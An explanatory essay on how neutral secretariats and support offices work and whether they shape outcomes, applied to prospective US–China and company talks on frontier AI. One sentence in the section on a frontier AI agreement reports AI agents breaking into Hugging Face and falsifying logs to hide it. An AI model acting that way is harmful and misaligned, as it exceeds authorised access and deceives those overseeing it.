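# Neutral Secretariats and Support Offices for International AI Negotiations

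## What is a neutral secretariat?

A secretariat is a standing staff that serves all the parties to a negotiation or an agreement. A party here is any state, company or armed movement that takes part in the talks or has to keep the resulting promises. Secretariat staff book rooms, circulate drafts and record who promised what. After the meetings, they collect reports and follow up on deadlines. Secretariats range from a handful of people to very large staffs, such as the Secretariat of the United Nations. A support office is a smaller or temporary staff that helps with the talks or helps only one party to them.

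A secretariat is neutral if it takes no side on the matters in dispute and the parties believe that it takes none. Their belief matters because a government will not hand over its papers to a secretariat it suspects of taking sides. States and companies that distrust one another need somebody to keep the minutes, and none wants another party to do it. Talks about common rules for the most powerful AI systems raise the same need, and the offices that already do this work for peace talks and treaties are the obvious models.

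Formal definitions differ mainly in how much discretion they leave the staff. A 2007 glossary for negotiators, reproduced on the United Nations environmental treaty portal InforMEA, narrowly defines a secretariat as a body under an international agreement that arranges and services the meetings of the governing body, helps the parties coordinate implementation, and does whatever else the parties assign to it. Andresen and Skjærseth (1999), cited in *Treaty secretariats in global environmental governance*, define it as an office the parties set up "to assist them in fulfilling the goals of the treaty". An ambitious secretary-general could justify much more under that wording than under the glossary's.

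A secretariat does not strictly need a treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, also uses the term for a permanent office that runs the day-to-day business of a series of summits. The memo describes some summits as having no secretariat, with a small team from the host country doing the work instead. This is cheap and quick, but records can be patchy and knowledge can be lost when the next host takes over.

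### Chairs, mediators, inspectors and advisers

Several other people around a negotiation do work that looks similar from outside.

A chair opens the meeting, calls on delegates to speak, and judges when they have agreed. The chair is often a politician from one of the parties. For example, the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *What is TCS* records that the Chinese premier Li Keqiang chaired the meeting of the leaders of China, Japan and South Korea in Chengdu in December 2019. The secretariat, which belongs to all three countries, provides administrative and technical support at such meetings. Delegates can more easily accept a chair who has a national interest if the person writing the record does not work for the chair.

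A mediator is more involved in the substance of a negotiation than a secretariat is. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) describes mediation as a process in which a third party, with the consent of the parties to a conflict, helps them to develop agreements that they can all accept. Mediators usually have wide freedom to propose procedures, but their freedom to propose the terms of a deal varies from case to case and can change during the talks. A secretariat may also draft text, but normally at the parties' request, and it has no mandate to push them towards a settlement. A secretariat can do most of its work after an agreement is signed, helping to carry it out. The guidance allows that mediation may also continue at that stage, but suggests that others may be better placed to help with implementation.

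An inspectorate checks whether the parties comply, whereas some secretariats only collect the reports that members write about themselves. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visit nuclear sites to verify what governments have declared about their nuclear material. One organisation can do both jobs, as at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where the inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat.

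An adviser works for one side and tries to get that side a better deal. It is hard to keep secretariat staff from becoming advisers, because small delegations constantly ask them for help, and refusing every request would leave the best-staffed governments with a large advantage. Under the United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, staff should not write speeches, arguments or proposals for a government on a question under discussion unless the head of their organisation approves. They may supply facts and technical advice, and may help to prepare a draft resolution. So a civil servant can explain what a clause would do and help put a delegate's idea into proper legal form, but should leave the delegate to argue for it.

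### Who owns the office

A joint office belongs to all the parties. The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, which opened in Seoul in September 2011, is an unusually clear example because its founding treaty is short and its three member countries have a long history of quarrels. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat* (2010; text from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) requires the secretariat to support the countries' summits and ministerial meetings, identify and evaluate possible joint projects, and keep a database of documents. The secretariat reports its project ideas to the three governments, and only they can adopt them.

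The treaty divides control of the office among the three countries. The post of secretary-general rotates from South Korea to Japan to China, and the other two countries each nominate a deputy. The three officials make decisions jointly by consensus, so none of them can be overruled by the others. The term was originally two years, but a later amendment, also published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, extended it to three.

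A lent office belongs to an outside state or organisation, which provides its own staff for the talks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, does this for the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that France and Canada launched to support responsible AI development. By borrowing an office, the parties get experienced staff at once and avoid negotiating a new institution. But the office is also tied to the lender's membership. Velasco and colleagues observe that China does not belong to the OECD, and that housing a secretariat in such an organisation can hinder trust.

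A support office for one party does not claim to be neutral. The Negotiations Support Unit, a team of lawyers and policy advisers, worked for the Palestine Liberation Organization in its talks with Israel. Such an office still belongs with joint and lent offices because unequal expertise is a problem for the talks as a whole. A delegation that cannot follow a technical annex may refuse to sign it, or sign and later feel cheated. United Nations mediation guidance therefore asks mediators to make sure that the parties have enough knowledge and skill to negotiate with confidence. An office's title is a poor guide to whom it serves. The United Nations' Mediation Support Unit has a similar name, but it serves mediators and the organisations behind them.

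### Neutrality, independence and impartiality

Neutrality, independence and impartiality are different qualities, though people often use the words interchangeably. A neutral secretariat takes no side on the matters in dispute, and the parties see it that way. An independent secretariat is free from control by any single government, donor or company. An impartial secretariat applies the same rules to every party.

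Suppose two rival governments agree to report every serious AI accident within 72 hours, and an office in a third country keeps the register. The office is impartial because it marks every late report as late, whichever government sent it. It is not independent, because one of the governments pays its entire budget and can replace its director at any time. It is also not neutral, because the director has told a newspaper that the deadline should be 24 hours, which that same government demanded in the talks and still wants.

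Suppose a private foundation with its own endowment takes over the register. The foundation is independent because no government or company controls it. But if it also campaigns for a ban on the largest AI systems, a company that builds them is unlikely to regard it as neutral.

A joint office is independent of any single member but still answers to its members collectively. The foreign ministers of China, Japan and South Korea, for example, supervise their secretariat and approve its budget. The rule for individual staff is usually stricter. Under the United Nations standards of conduct, international civil servants must not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside body, and they must consider how their conduct may look to others. Velasco and colleagues apply a similar test to the whole office, looking at its funding, staffing and decision-making.

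United Nations documents do not always use "neutrality" in the sense given here. Under the United Nations principles of peacekeeping, peacekeepers should be impartial towards the parties but "not neutral in the execution of their mandate", like a referee who favours neither team but still penalises fouls. The mediation guidance also distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, because a United Nations mediator usually has a mandate to uphold certain universal principles and so cannot be indifferent to what the parties sign. Similarly, a treaty secretariat should not be neutral about whether members keep the treaty. In the register example, the existing deadline binds both governments until they change it, so recording that one government missed it does not take a side in the argument over a new deadline, though that government may disagree.

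Dag Hammarskjöld, who led the United Nations from 1953 to 1961, used "neutrality" in yet another sense, to mean a kind of integrity. UN Today's *The UN must be impartial to the parties* reproduces a passage in which he argued that if respect for law and truth brings an international civil servant into conflict with some interest, "that conflict is a sign of his neutrality". This standard is attractive for an official under attack, but it is less useful to an office that depends on consent, because the official could meet it in full and still have one of the parties stop dealing with him.

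### Who pays and who works there

Suppose an office costs four million dollars a year, and its four members have agreed on a scale under which each owes one million. Those payments are assessed contributions. The shares need not be equal; the United Nations, for example, charges its richer members more. If a fifth government chooses to send half a million and can stop at any time, that is a voluntary contribution. If a company sends another half a million on condition that the office spends it only on a database of safety tests, that is an earmarked voluntary contribution.

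The three member governments fund the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat in equal shares, and South Korea, as the host country, also provides the premises. The governments owe their shares "subject to their respective national laws and regulations", so the agreed scale does not fully guarantee payment. The mediation guidance advises mediators to refuse outside financial support whose conditions would affect the impartiality of the process, but it does not specify which conditions would.

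An office can hire its own employees, whom it pays and can dismiss. It can also take people on secondment, where a government or company lends an employee but keeps paying the salary or holds the person's old post open. Secondment brings in expertise that a small office could not afford, and it gives the lender one of its own people inside the office.

The trilateral treaty gives the secretary-general less control over seconded staff than over direct hires. The secretary-general hires the general service staff and can dismiss them, but the three governments second the professional staff, who do the substantive work. If a seconded staff member proves unsuitable, the secretary-general can consult the deputies and then suggest that the home government end the appointment. The United Nations standards of conduct, by contrast, apply equally to seconded staff, who do not represent the governments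 that lent them.

### What a frontier AI agreement would cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An agreement on frontier AI would be a set of promises about how to test, guard and release such systems, and whom to tell when one does something dangerous. Parts of such an agreement already exist. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed voluntary safety commitments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the official texts, which give the dialogue two different names. *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint) reports that the talks aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and provide a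 direct line for serious incidents. A larger agreement could cover roughly the same topics.

The main likely parties are the United States, China and the few companies that build these systems, and they have reasons to be wary of one another. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Either government can therefore read a proposed limit as an attempt to secure the lead for the other. The companies also compete with one another, and they hold most of the technical facts a government would need to judge whether anyone was keeping a promise. VOA mentions that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A useful report on such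 an incident would be sensitive because it would have to explain what the agents could do and which safeguards failed, details that would interest a rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel between the two countries would probably need its own technical staff, and that its survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

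## What do these offices do, and do they change what is agreed?

Most of the work is arranging meetings. The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi serves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Bauer (2007) reports in *The Ozone Secretariat* that conferences took up 85 to 90 per cent of its budget. Its staff of about 18, including support staff, also advised governments, drafted decisions and handled the reports the treaty requires from governments. Bauer interviewed the staff in 2003 and 2006. His study is a good guide to the daily work because the office was so small that each programme officer did what a whole department would do elsewhere.

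### Preparing and running the talks

These offices find meeting dates, hire interpreters and send out the papers. The Ozone Secretariat also pays for delegates from developing countries to travel to its meetings. Where no office does this work, one of the parties has to organise the meetings and gains some control over the timetable and the guest list, and governments that cannot afford the flights may not attend.

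Organisers' smaller choices, such as who speaks first, can also matter. In Apolitical's *What characterises a good President and a good Presidency?*, Yvo de Boer, a former head of the United Nations climate secretariat, describes a Japanese negotiator who kept rejecting proposals. She sat next to de Boer and his colleagues, so they asked her first. During a break, her right-hand man told de Boer that her minister had instructed her to go along with the consensus. When she spoke first, there was no consensus to follow, so she said no. The organisers then went round the table in the other direction, which solved the problem.

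A record has to show what the delegates agreed, what they left open and who objected. In the earlier example, two governments promise to report serious AI accidents within 72 hours. One delegation writes down that the 72 hours start when the accident happens, while the other writes that they start when engineers confirm the cause. Without shared minutes, neither may notice the difference until the first accident, and then each can cite its own notes as proof.

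Suppose ten governments each submit a draft article on reporting accidents. Each delegation would have to make 45 comparisons to check every draft against every other. Secretariat staff can instead compile a single document that gives the shared wording once and marks the alternatives where governments differ. Without this document, talks tend to start from the first draft submitted or from the largest delegation's draft. Compiling it takes judgement. If staff treat "serious accident" and "accident that causes serious harm" as the same proposal, then before the meeting opens they have already removed one government's proposal to include near misses.

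Ministers cannot sign a text full of alternatives, so at some stage the chair has to propose a compromise. In *A Special Relationship*, Depledge (2007) argues from the climate negotiations that the chair and the secretariat depend on each other to do this. The chair has the political authority to lead but needs the secretariat's knowledge to lead effectively. The staff need the chair to take responsibility for their contributions, which gives them what Depledge calls a "veil of legitimacy". She also finds that this relationship is personal and can go wrong. A chair with no secretariat would probably ask officials from home to write the compromise, and the other delegations would then read it as a proposal from the chair's country.

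Delegates also need facts they can all use. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can ask for exemptions for uses of a banned chemical that they consider critical, and a panel of technical and economic experts advises on the requests. Secretariat staff told Bauer that their expertise had helped the panel make progress several times. Many national officials, especially in developing countries, found the treaty's rules overwhelming and relied on the secretariat for advice. Without a common source, the delegations with the most experts supply the figures, and everyone else has to trust them or refuse to decide.

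### Between meetings and after signature

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year, but questions come up in between. More than a hundred developing countries have a National Ozone Unit, a small team, usually attached to the environment ministry, that keeps in touch with the secretariat. Secretariat staff also attend regional workshops, where they explain to technical officials what is politically at stake in the papers for the next conference. One officer told Bauer that the trick was to clarify an issue without appearing to give advice, because governments dislike being advised in public. Without this kind of contact, a misunderstanding can last until the next annual meeting, and by then a minister may have defended it in a speech.

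It can be hard to tell which rules each government has accepted. Of the 189 parties to the Montreal Protocol in 2005, 179 had ratified the London amendment, 168 the Copenhagen amendment, 136 the Montreal amendment and 100 the Beijing amendment. The secretariat therefore had to treat each amendment almost as a separate treaty, with its own members and reporting duties. Without a register of ratifications, governments could argue about whether a rule applied to them before they discussed whether they had broken it.

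The secretariat then collects reports on whether governments have kept their promises. It can spot a missing report much more easily than a false one, because the governments write the reports and control the information. Bauer describes how the United States angered other delegations by withholding data on its producers of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An American court later ordered the government to disclose the data, but the secretariat had no comparable power.

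New ministers and diplomats inherit promises they did not make. Without a briefing, a new government may reopen a question its predecessor settled, unknowingly break a promise, or have to ask a rival delegation what the agreement means. The Ozone Secretariat publishes and regularly updates a handbook on the treaty and its amendments, and Bauer writes that many delegates admit they would be lost without the staff's guidance.

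### How an office could have handled the Seoul pledge

At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments persuaded AI companies to promise to present risk management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris in 2025. Such a framework typically explains which dangers a company will look for in its systems and what it will do if it finds them. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' regular schedule with turning early discussions into firm commitments, and they recommend meetings between summits to track progress. The summits had no permanent office to do this. The example below uses four invented companies to show what such an office could have done.

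The office would start with a register. This is the entry for the first company, Alder:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | To present a framework for managing risk at the Paris summit |
| Source | The pledge as Alder signed it, with the date |
| Contact | Alder's head of safety, and a deputy |
| Deadline | The opening day of the summit |
| Evidence | A dated public document that Alder confirms is its framework |
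| Open question | Does a framework count if it covers only Alder's newest model? |
| Status | Awaiting evidence |

The line on evidence would take the most work. To "present" a framework could mean publishing it, describing it in a speech or showing it to governments in private. The office could not choose between these meanings itself, because that would amount to rewriting the pledge, so it would have to ask the companies and governments. The best time to ask is several months before the summit, when nobody yet knows whom the answer will embarrass.

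The final deadline needs some earlier ones. Six months before the summit, the office could ask each company to name a contact and confirm how it understands the promise. Three months before, it could circulate the parties' answers to the open questions, and a month before, it could send a reminder. On the opening day, it would save a dated copy of every framework, since companies revise their web pages. Each company would then have a week to correct factual errors in its entry before the office published this status report:

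| Company | Evidence on the opening day | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | A public framework, nine days old | Presented on time |
| Birch | A blog post that promises a framework by the summer | Not presented |
| Cedar | A letter stating that a confidential framework exists | Unconfirmed, because the office has seen no document |
| Dogwood | None, and no reply to two reminders | Not presented |

If Birch published its framework in June, the office would change the entry to "presented late" and keep the earlier entry on file. A minister who started in July could then see what had happened without asking Birch.

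The report does not grade the frameworks, so Alder could be listed as "presented on time" with three vague pages. The staff could check whether a framework contains each element named in the pledge, since that only requires comparing two texts. Judging whether the safety measures are adequate would require technical experts and a mandate from the parties, and a company with a bad grade would probably accuse the office of taking sides.

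Outside researchers who track AI pledges can compile a similar table. But they cannot decide for the companies and governments what counts as evidence, and companies have less reason to answer their letters.

### Why governments create an office, or avoid one

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, ask why states use formal organisations for everything from routine business to major conflicts. They assume that states use organisations to achieve their own ends, and identify centralisation and independence as the two properties that make organisations useful for this.

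Centralisation reduces the number of reporting channels. Twenty parties need 190 channels to exchange reports directly with one another, but only 20 if they all report to one office. In the Seoul example, centralisation would also give everyone the same register, and independence would prevent Birch from editing its own status.

Abbott and Snidal support their theory with a wide range of examples. Examples are a reasonable way to show why governments might want an organisation, but they do not measure how often an organisation changes a result.

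Governments sometimes have good reasons to do without a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states prefer informal bodies when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or want weaker enforcement. They also provide a list of such bodies, intended to be comprehensive. Their argument suggests that states often choose not to have a secretariat. The companies at Seoul may have signed partly because nobody had defined "present", and a register would have removed that ambiguity. Some agreements also survive without an office, as the Antarctic Treaty did for decades.

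### Climate and ozone compared

An office can be useful without having influence of its own. To have influence, its staff must cause governments to do something they would not otherwise have done. *Managers of Global Change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) is the best-known attempt to compare the influence of secretariats. It tries to explain why influence varies greatly among international bureaucracies, even though most have similar mandates and answer to governments in similar ways. Its nine case studies range from the World Bank's environment department to the secretariats of the United Nations climate and desertification treaties.

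The researchers looked for three ways an office can have influence: by changing what people know or believe, by shaping the negotiation of rules, and by helping countries carry the rules out. They also considered three explanations for the differences between offices: their formal powers and resources, the nature of the problem, and their staff and leadership.

In his ozone study for this project, Bauer found that the secretariat had a moderate influence on knowledge and negotiation. For example, it worked to keep ozone on the agenda after the treaty's early success had persuaded many governments that the job was done. It did much less to help countries carry out the rules, because a separate fund and several larger agencies handled the money and training.

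Drafting gave the staff their most interesting opportunity for influence. Several officers told Bauer that delegates treated the secretariat's drafts as authoritative. The staff could predict which phrases would cause trouble and choose wording that governments would accept or, occasionally, overlook. They could also make governments notice an issue, for instance by including a clause that required the secretariat to monitor progress on a particular obligation. If nobody objected, the secretariat would gain a mandate to ask about it at later meetings. A government that disliked the clause would have to ask for its removal, which would draw attention to the issue it wanted to avoid.

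The secretariat's head played this down, telling Bauer that a draft had no relevance until the parties adopted it. Both accounts could be true, since governments have the last word but do not read every line with equal care. The evidence is fairly thin. Bauer relied heavily on interviews with the staff, who may overstate their importance out of pride or understate it out of caution. He also describes the monitoring clause as something the staff could do, and does not trace a particular clause from their draft to a final decision.

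Per-Olof Busch studied the climate secretariat for the same project and reached a much harsher verdict. *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies* (Hickmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts that he called it a "technocratic bureaucracy" without any autonomous political influence and described it as living in a straitjacket. Size cannot explain the contrast, since the climate secretariat grew from about a dozen people in 1991 to about 500, with a budget of some 90 million dollars a year, while the ozone office remained tiny.

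Busch attributed the difference mainly to the problem of climate change itself, and Bauer's findings fit this explanation. No country gains from a thinner ozone layer, and by the time of Bauer's study most governments no longer gave the subject much attention, so they could leave details to a few trusted experts. Climate policy affects energy and industry almost everywhere, so governments have strong reasons to watch the secretariat closely. Frontier AI looks more like climate than ozone in this respect. The United States and China would probably read every line of a draft, and a new office should expect little room to steer them.

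The comparison is flawed, however, because the conditions that gave the ozone staff some freedom also made the treaty more likely to succeed without them. Bauer acknowledges that scientists had built a strong case, businesses had found profitable substitutes for the banned chemicals, and leaders in powerful countries were worried. He still concludes that the secretariat made a difference, in "an unspectacular way", but he cannot measure how much of the success was due to it.

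### What changed in the climate talks

The climate secretariat has moved beyond its narrow role. Hickmann and colleagues studied three initiatives, mostly from the years after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, in which it worked with cities, companies and civil society groups. It aimed to build momentum and nudge national governments into more ambitious action. The researchers call this orchestration, because the secretariat influences governments through other groups. They analysed official documents and interviewed 17 people from the secretariat, local governments and non-governmental organisations. They conclude that the secretariat changed how others behaved, but they do not claim that it substantially altered climate politics.

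*Brokering Climate Action* (2020) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion using a different method. Its researchers mapped the secretariat's links with other organisations and then conducted 33 interviews. They suggest that the secretariat may gradually be moving from a rather neutral role to a proactive one. A secretariat for rival AI powers might find this shift difficult. If its staff worked with campaigners or companies to pressure a government, that government could reasonably stop treating them as neutral.

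Officials may also have more influence early on. *Leadership and Climate Talks* (2013), a study of how climate change first reached the international agenda, finds that individuals had plenty of room to lead while states were largely absent. By the negotiations that preceded the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, traditional bargaining between states was prominent. Key officials could still be effective but needed to work with the most important governments. This suggests that an AI office would have its best chance to shape an agreement before the main governments settle their positions.

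The most useful comparison may be between two climate summits. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to reach the comprehensive global deal they wanted, but at Cancún in 2010 they reached an agreement. Researchers at the London School of Economics drew on 55 confidential interviews with senior negotiators, United Nations officials, summit organisers and observers. They concluded that poor management by the Danish hosts and the climate secretariat was partly to blame for the failure at Copenhagen, and that better management was a major factor in the success at Cancún. Their paper also considers other explanations, including national interests and the distribution of power.

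Comparing the Copenhagen and Cancún summits gives better evidence than studying one successful treaty, because largely the same governments discussed the same problem with the same secretariat's help. But Mexico had replaced Denmark as host, so it is difficult to separate the secretariat's contribution from the host's. The delegates at Cancún had also just watched a summit fail, and many must have wanted to avoid another failure. The two agreements also differed in ambition, as governments did not adopt a new global climate treaty until Paris in 2015. Finally, the people interviewed knew how each summit had ended, and may have remembered Copenhagen as badly run because it collapsed.

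### Could governments do the work themselves?

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik thinks scholars have greatly exaggerated the influence of international officials. Governments employ millions of people, gather enormous amounts of information and have long experience of negotiating, and in *A New Statecraft?* (1999) he asks why they would need a handful of international officials to supply them with ideas.

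He argues that officials can make a difference only under two conditions. First, a lack of some information or idea must be keeping governments from a deal that would benefit them all, or the officials have nothing to fix. Second, the officials must be better placed than any government to provide what is missing, since otherwise an interested government can do the job.

Moravcsik tested this on five major negotiations in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. They produced the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s, the common agricultural policy in the 1960s, the European Monetary System in the 1970s, the Single European Act in the 1980s and the Maastricht Treaty in the 1990s. He chose them because the Community's officials had no formal power over the outcome, so any influence those officials had must have come from persuasion.

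He then set out five possible sources of influence. Officials might be unusually creative, impartial, legitimate in the eyes of the public, expert in technical matters, or good at organising support across ministries and countries. From each he derived predictions about who would make proposals, when, and on which subjects they would succeed. For example, if influence comes from impartiality, officials should matter most where governments are fighting hardest over who gets what, as they did over farm subsidies. The evidence did not support this. He found that intervention by officials was generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive".

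Moravcsik's argument about impartiality is a particular problem for a neutral office. A government that hides its real limits from its rivals has a similar reason to hide them from a mediator, even a neutral one, who might use them to press for a compromise. An office might do better if it could promise confidentiality and had a record of keeping such promises, but his argument is a good reason not to assume that parties will tell even a trusted secretariat everything.

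The exception was the Single European Act, which made it easier for the Community to remove trade barriers such as differing product standards and customs formalities. Officials at the European Commission, the Community's executive, combined many separate technical proposals into a plan for a single market, and members of the European Parliament helped to promote it. They also encouraged large companies to support it. National governments had struggled to combine the proposals because they cut across so many ministries, and no single minister or interest group had both the knowledge and the incentive to do it.

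Even here, Moravcsik considers the officials' influence secondary. They helped governments reach a broader agreement, probably sooner, but did not change how the gains were shared. Jacques Delors, the incoming president of the Commission, would have preferred to start with monetary union or defence, but he found that only the single market had wide support among governments, and they agreed to that. National leaders and their representatives then struck the key bargains themselves.

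Oran Young, another scholar of negotiation, objected that skilled leaders can break deadlocks that threats and bluffing create, and pointed to talks that took many years or failed. Moravcsik (1999), in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, replied that the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics. He notes that East–West talks on nuclear weapons moved slowly for years, then concluded almost at once after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims, which a better mediator could not have done.

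Moravcsik's cases are also unusually favourable to his view. The European governments were democratic and well staffed, and they knew one another well. French and German leaders often met each of their counterparts several times in six months, and junior officials met hundreds of times. Moravcsik accepts that states may find it harder to identify a good deal when there are more of them, when some are less sophisticated or when the rules are looser. The United States and China have far less routine contact on AI. An office could therefore contribute more there, though the two governments would have stronger reasons to keep secrets from it.

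Moravcsik studied whether senior officials provided political leadership. He did not ask whether governments could manage without administrative support such as minute-taking. A separate secretariat, which belonged to the Council of Ministers, supported national leaders when they negotiated the Single European Act. His findings are compatible with the view that a secretariat saves time and prevents misunderstandings, but they are much harder to reconcile with the hope that it will persuade reluctant governments to agree.

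### Why the question is hard to settle

A case study can show that governments in the ozone negotiations adopted a compromise proposed by a secretariat official. But because nobody can rerun the negotiations without the secretariat, it is hard to show whether a national delegation, such as Norway's, would soon have proposed something similar.

Mostafa Tolba led the United Nations Environment Programme during the early ozone talks, and Bauer reports near-unanimous praise for his part in them. His successor in the ozone work, Madhava Sarma, also has a reputation for breaking deadlocks. One senior officer told Bauer that both men often settled controversial issues informally before the official negotiations began. Moravcsik, however, cites Tolba as an example of how scholars go wrong when they pick a negotiation that succeeded, find an energetic official and credit him with the success. If plenty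 of people were ready to play the same role, Moravcsik argues, the one who played it explains the success no better than the presence of oxygen explains a particular fire.

Studying more failures would help but would not solve the problem, because staff may leave out ideas they expect powerful governments to reject. If governments then accept nearly everything in a draft, this could mean either that the staff had great influence or that they were very cautious. Hickmann and colleagues acknowledge a long-standing criticism that international bureaucracies end up anticipating what the strongest governments want.

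The veil that Depledge describes also makes the secretariat's influence hard to measure. If the staff write a compromise and the chair presents it as his own, the official record will show the chair's name. A historian who relies on the documents may then miss the secretariat's work, while former staff may overstate it in interviews. Comparing the staff's surviving drafts with the final text would help, but it would not show what the governments would have written on their own.

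The simpler functions are easier to test. In the Seoul example, the office could send early reminders to a random half of the companies and compare how many in each half presented a framework on time. With so few companies, the result would be rough, and the companies left out might complain. The office could not test compromise drafting this way, because all the parties have to negotiate over the same text.

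## Must an office be neutral to be believed?

Anyone who carries messages between two governments sometimes has to deliver bad news, for example that the other side will walk out unless it gets a concession. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argues that a government is more likely to believe such news from a messenger with a stake in the outcome than from a neutral one, though most people would expect the opposite.

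Talks often fail because neither side knows how determined the other is. A government cannot prove its determination by announcing that it will not back down, because it would announce the same thing if it were bluffing. Economists call such statements cheap talk, since the speaker gives up nothing by making them. A go-between's warning is cheap talk too, so the listener has to ask what the go-between would gain by lying.

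### A warning that carries no information

Suppose government A wants a rule that every serious AI accident must be reported within 24 hours, but could accept 72 hours. Government B may be tough or weak. If A insists on 24 hours, a tough B will leave and the talks will collapse. A weak B will usually give in, and the talks will collapse only 5 per cent of the time. If A accepts 72 hours, either kind of B will sign.

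A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is tough, and will concede only if that chance rises above 50 per cent. This threshold makes sense if, for example, A values the 24-hour deal at 100 points, the 72-hour deal at 47.5 and a collapse at zero. At 30 per cent, pressing is worth an average of 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 points to A, more than the 47.5 from conceding, so A presses. The risk of collapse is then 33.5 per cent, made up of 30 per cent from a tough B and 3.5 per cent from a weak one.

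Now add a go-between who has found out which kind of B it is, and who wants only to avoid a collapse. If B is tough, a warning that A believes cuts the risk from 100 per cent to zero. If B is weak, the same warning is false, but it still cuts the risk from 5 per cent to zero. She therefore warns A in both cases. A can work this out, so hearing the warning tells it nothing:

chance that B is tough, given a warning = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

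A presses as before, and the talks are as likely to collapse as they would be without her. Even when B really is tough and she says so, A ignores her.

By contrast, a go-between who shares A's interests tells A to press if B is weak, because pressing is worth 95 points to A and conceding only 47.5. She warns only if B is tough, so A believes the warning and concedes. The talks now collapse only when a weak B unexpectedly walks out, which happens 3.5 per cent of the time. Even though she is on A's side, B has no reason to object to her, because a tough B gets a concession it would not otherwise have had and a weak B faces the same demand as before.

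She does not have to share A's interests fully. Suppose she loses 100 points if the talks collapse and gains a fixed fraction of whatever A scores. If she is honest when B is weak, she loses 5 points on average and gains that fraction of 47.5 points. She will therefore be honest if the fraction is above about 11 per cent.

The fraction is so low because she knows for certain which kind of B she is dealing with. In Kydd's own model, her information can be wrong, B's cost of fighting can take any value within a range, and A chooses how much to concede. The go-between gets β times A's share of what is in dispute, and loses something if there is a conflict. If β is zero, she does not care who gets what, which is what Kydd means by "unbiased". If β is one, she values A's share as highly as A does. For his diagrams, Kydd assumes that her information is wrong 40 per cent of the time and that she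 loses as much from conflict as A does. Under his formulas, she is then honest only if β is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below this range, she exaggerates B's resolve in order to keep the peace. Above it, she values A's share so highly that she urges A to stand firm when A would rather give way.

### Two warnings about war

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. According to Haig, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia and Russian officials were warning that it was preparing a ground invasion, the Russian envoy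 Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. Russia was friendly to Serbia and did not want it to give in needlessly. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms.

The contrast fits the theory, but Milosevic had also endured weeks of bombing, which may have persuaded him more than anything Russia told him. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the invasion threat mattered little. The Falklands case illustrates the theory better because Haig's warning was accurate and still failed to persuade Galtieri, though he might have dismissed it from anyone.

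Kydd also notes that the ideal go-between, who favours A but knows B well, is hard to find, because people who know B well often come to sympathise with B. She can't simply ask B either, because B may bluff her too. She needs other sources, such as intelligence services, which Russia and the United States have but a small secretariat does not.

### Vouching for a promise

After the signing, A worries instead about whether B will keep its promise. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds that a biased go-between is usually the wrong person to reassure A. The article's working paper, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), sets out the model in detail. Each side can cooperate or cheat, and some would prefer to cheat even if the other side cooperated. The go-between has seen how both sides behaved in the past and privately tells each whether the other is trustworthy.

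Suppose she values a deal at 10 points if both sides keep it, at minus 20 if A keeps it but B breaks it, and at zero if there is no deal. A will sign only if she vouches for B. If she thinks B is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, vouching is worth 9 − 2 = 7 points to her, so she vouches. If she thinks B is only 40 per cent likely to keep its word, vouching is worth 4 − 12 = −8 points, so she warns A not to sign. A can therefore believe her.

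If she cared only about cooperation, she would lose nothing from a broken deal, and vouching for the unreliable B would be worth 4 points to her. She would vouch for everyone, and A would learn nothing. The same happens if she favours B and gains from its cheating. If she favours A, she can be honest with A about B, but B cannot trust what she says about A. To be honest with both sides in a single round of talks, she has to prefer no deal to a deal that either side breaks. Kydd calls this being exploitation averse. He shows that she can have this preference because she wants a moderate settlement, as long as she does not dislike conflict so much that she would say anything to prevent it.

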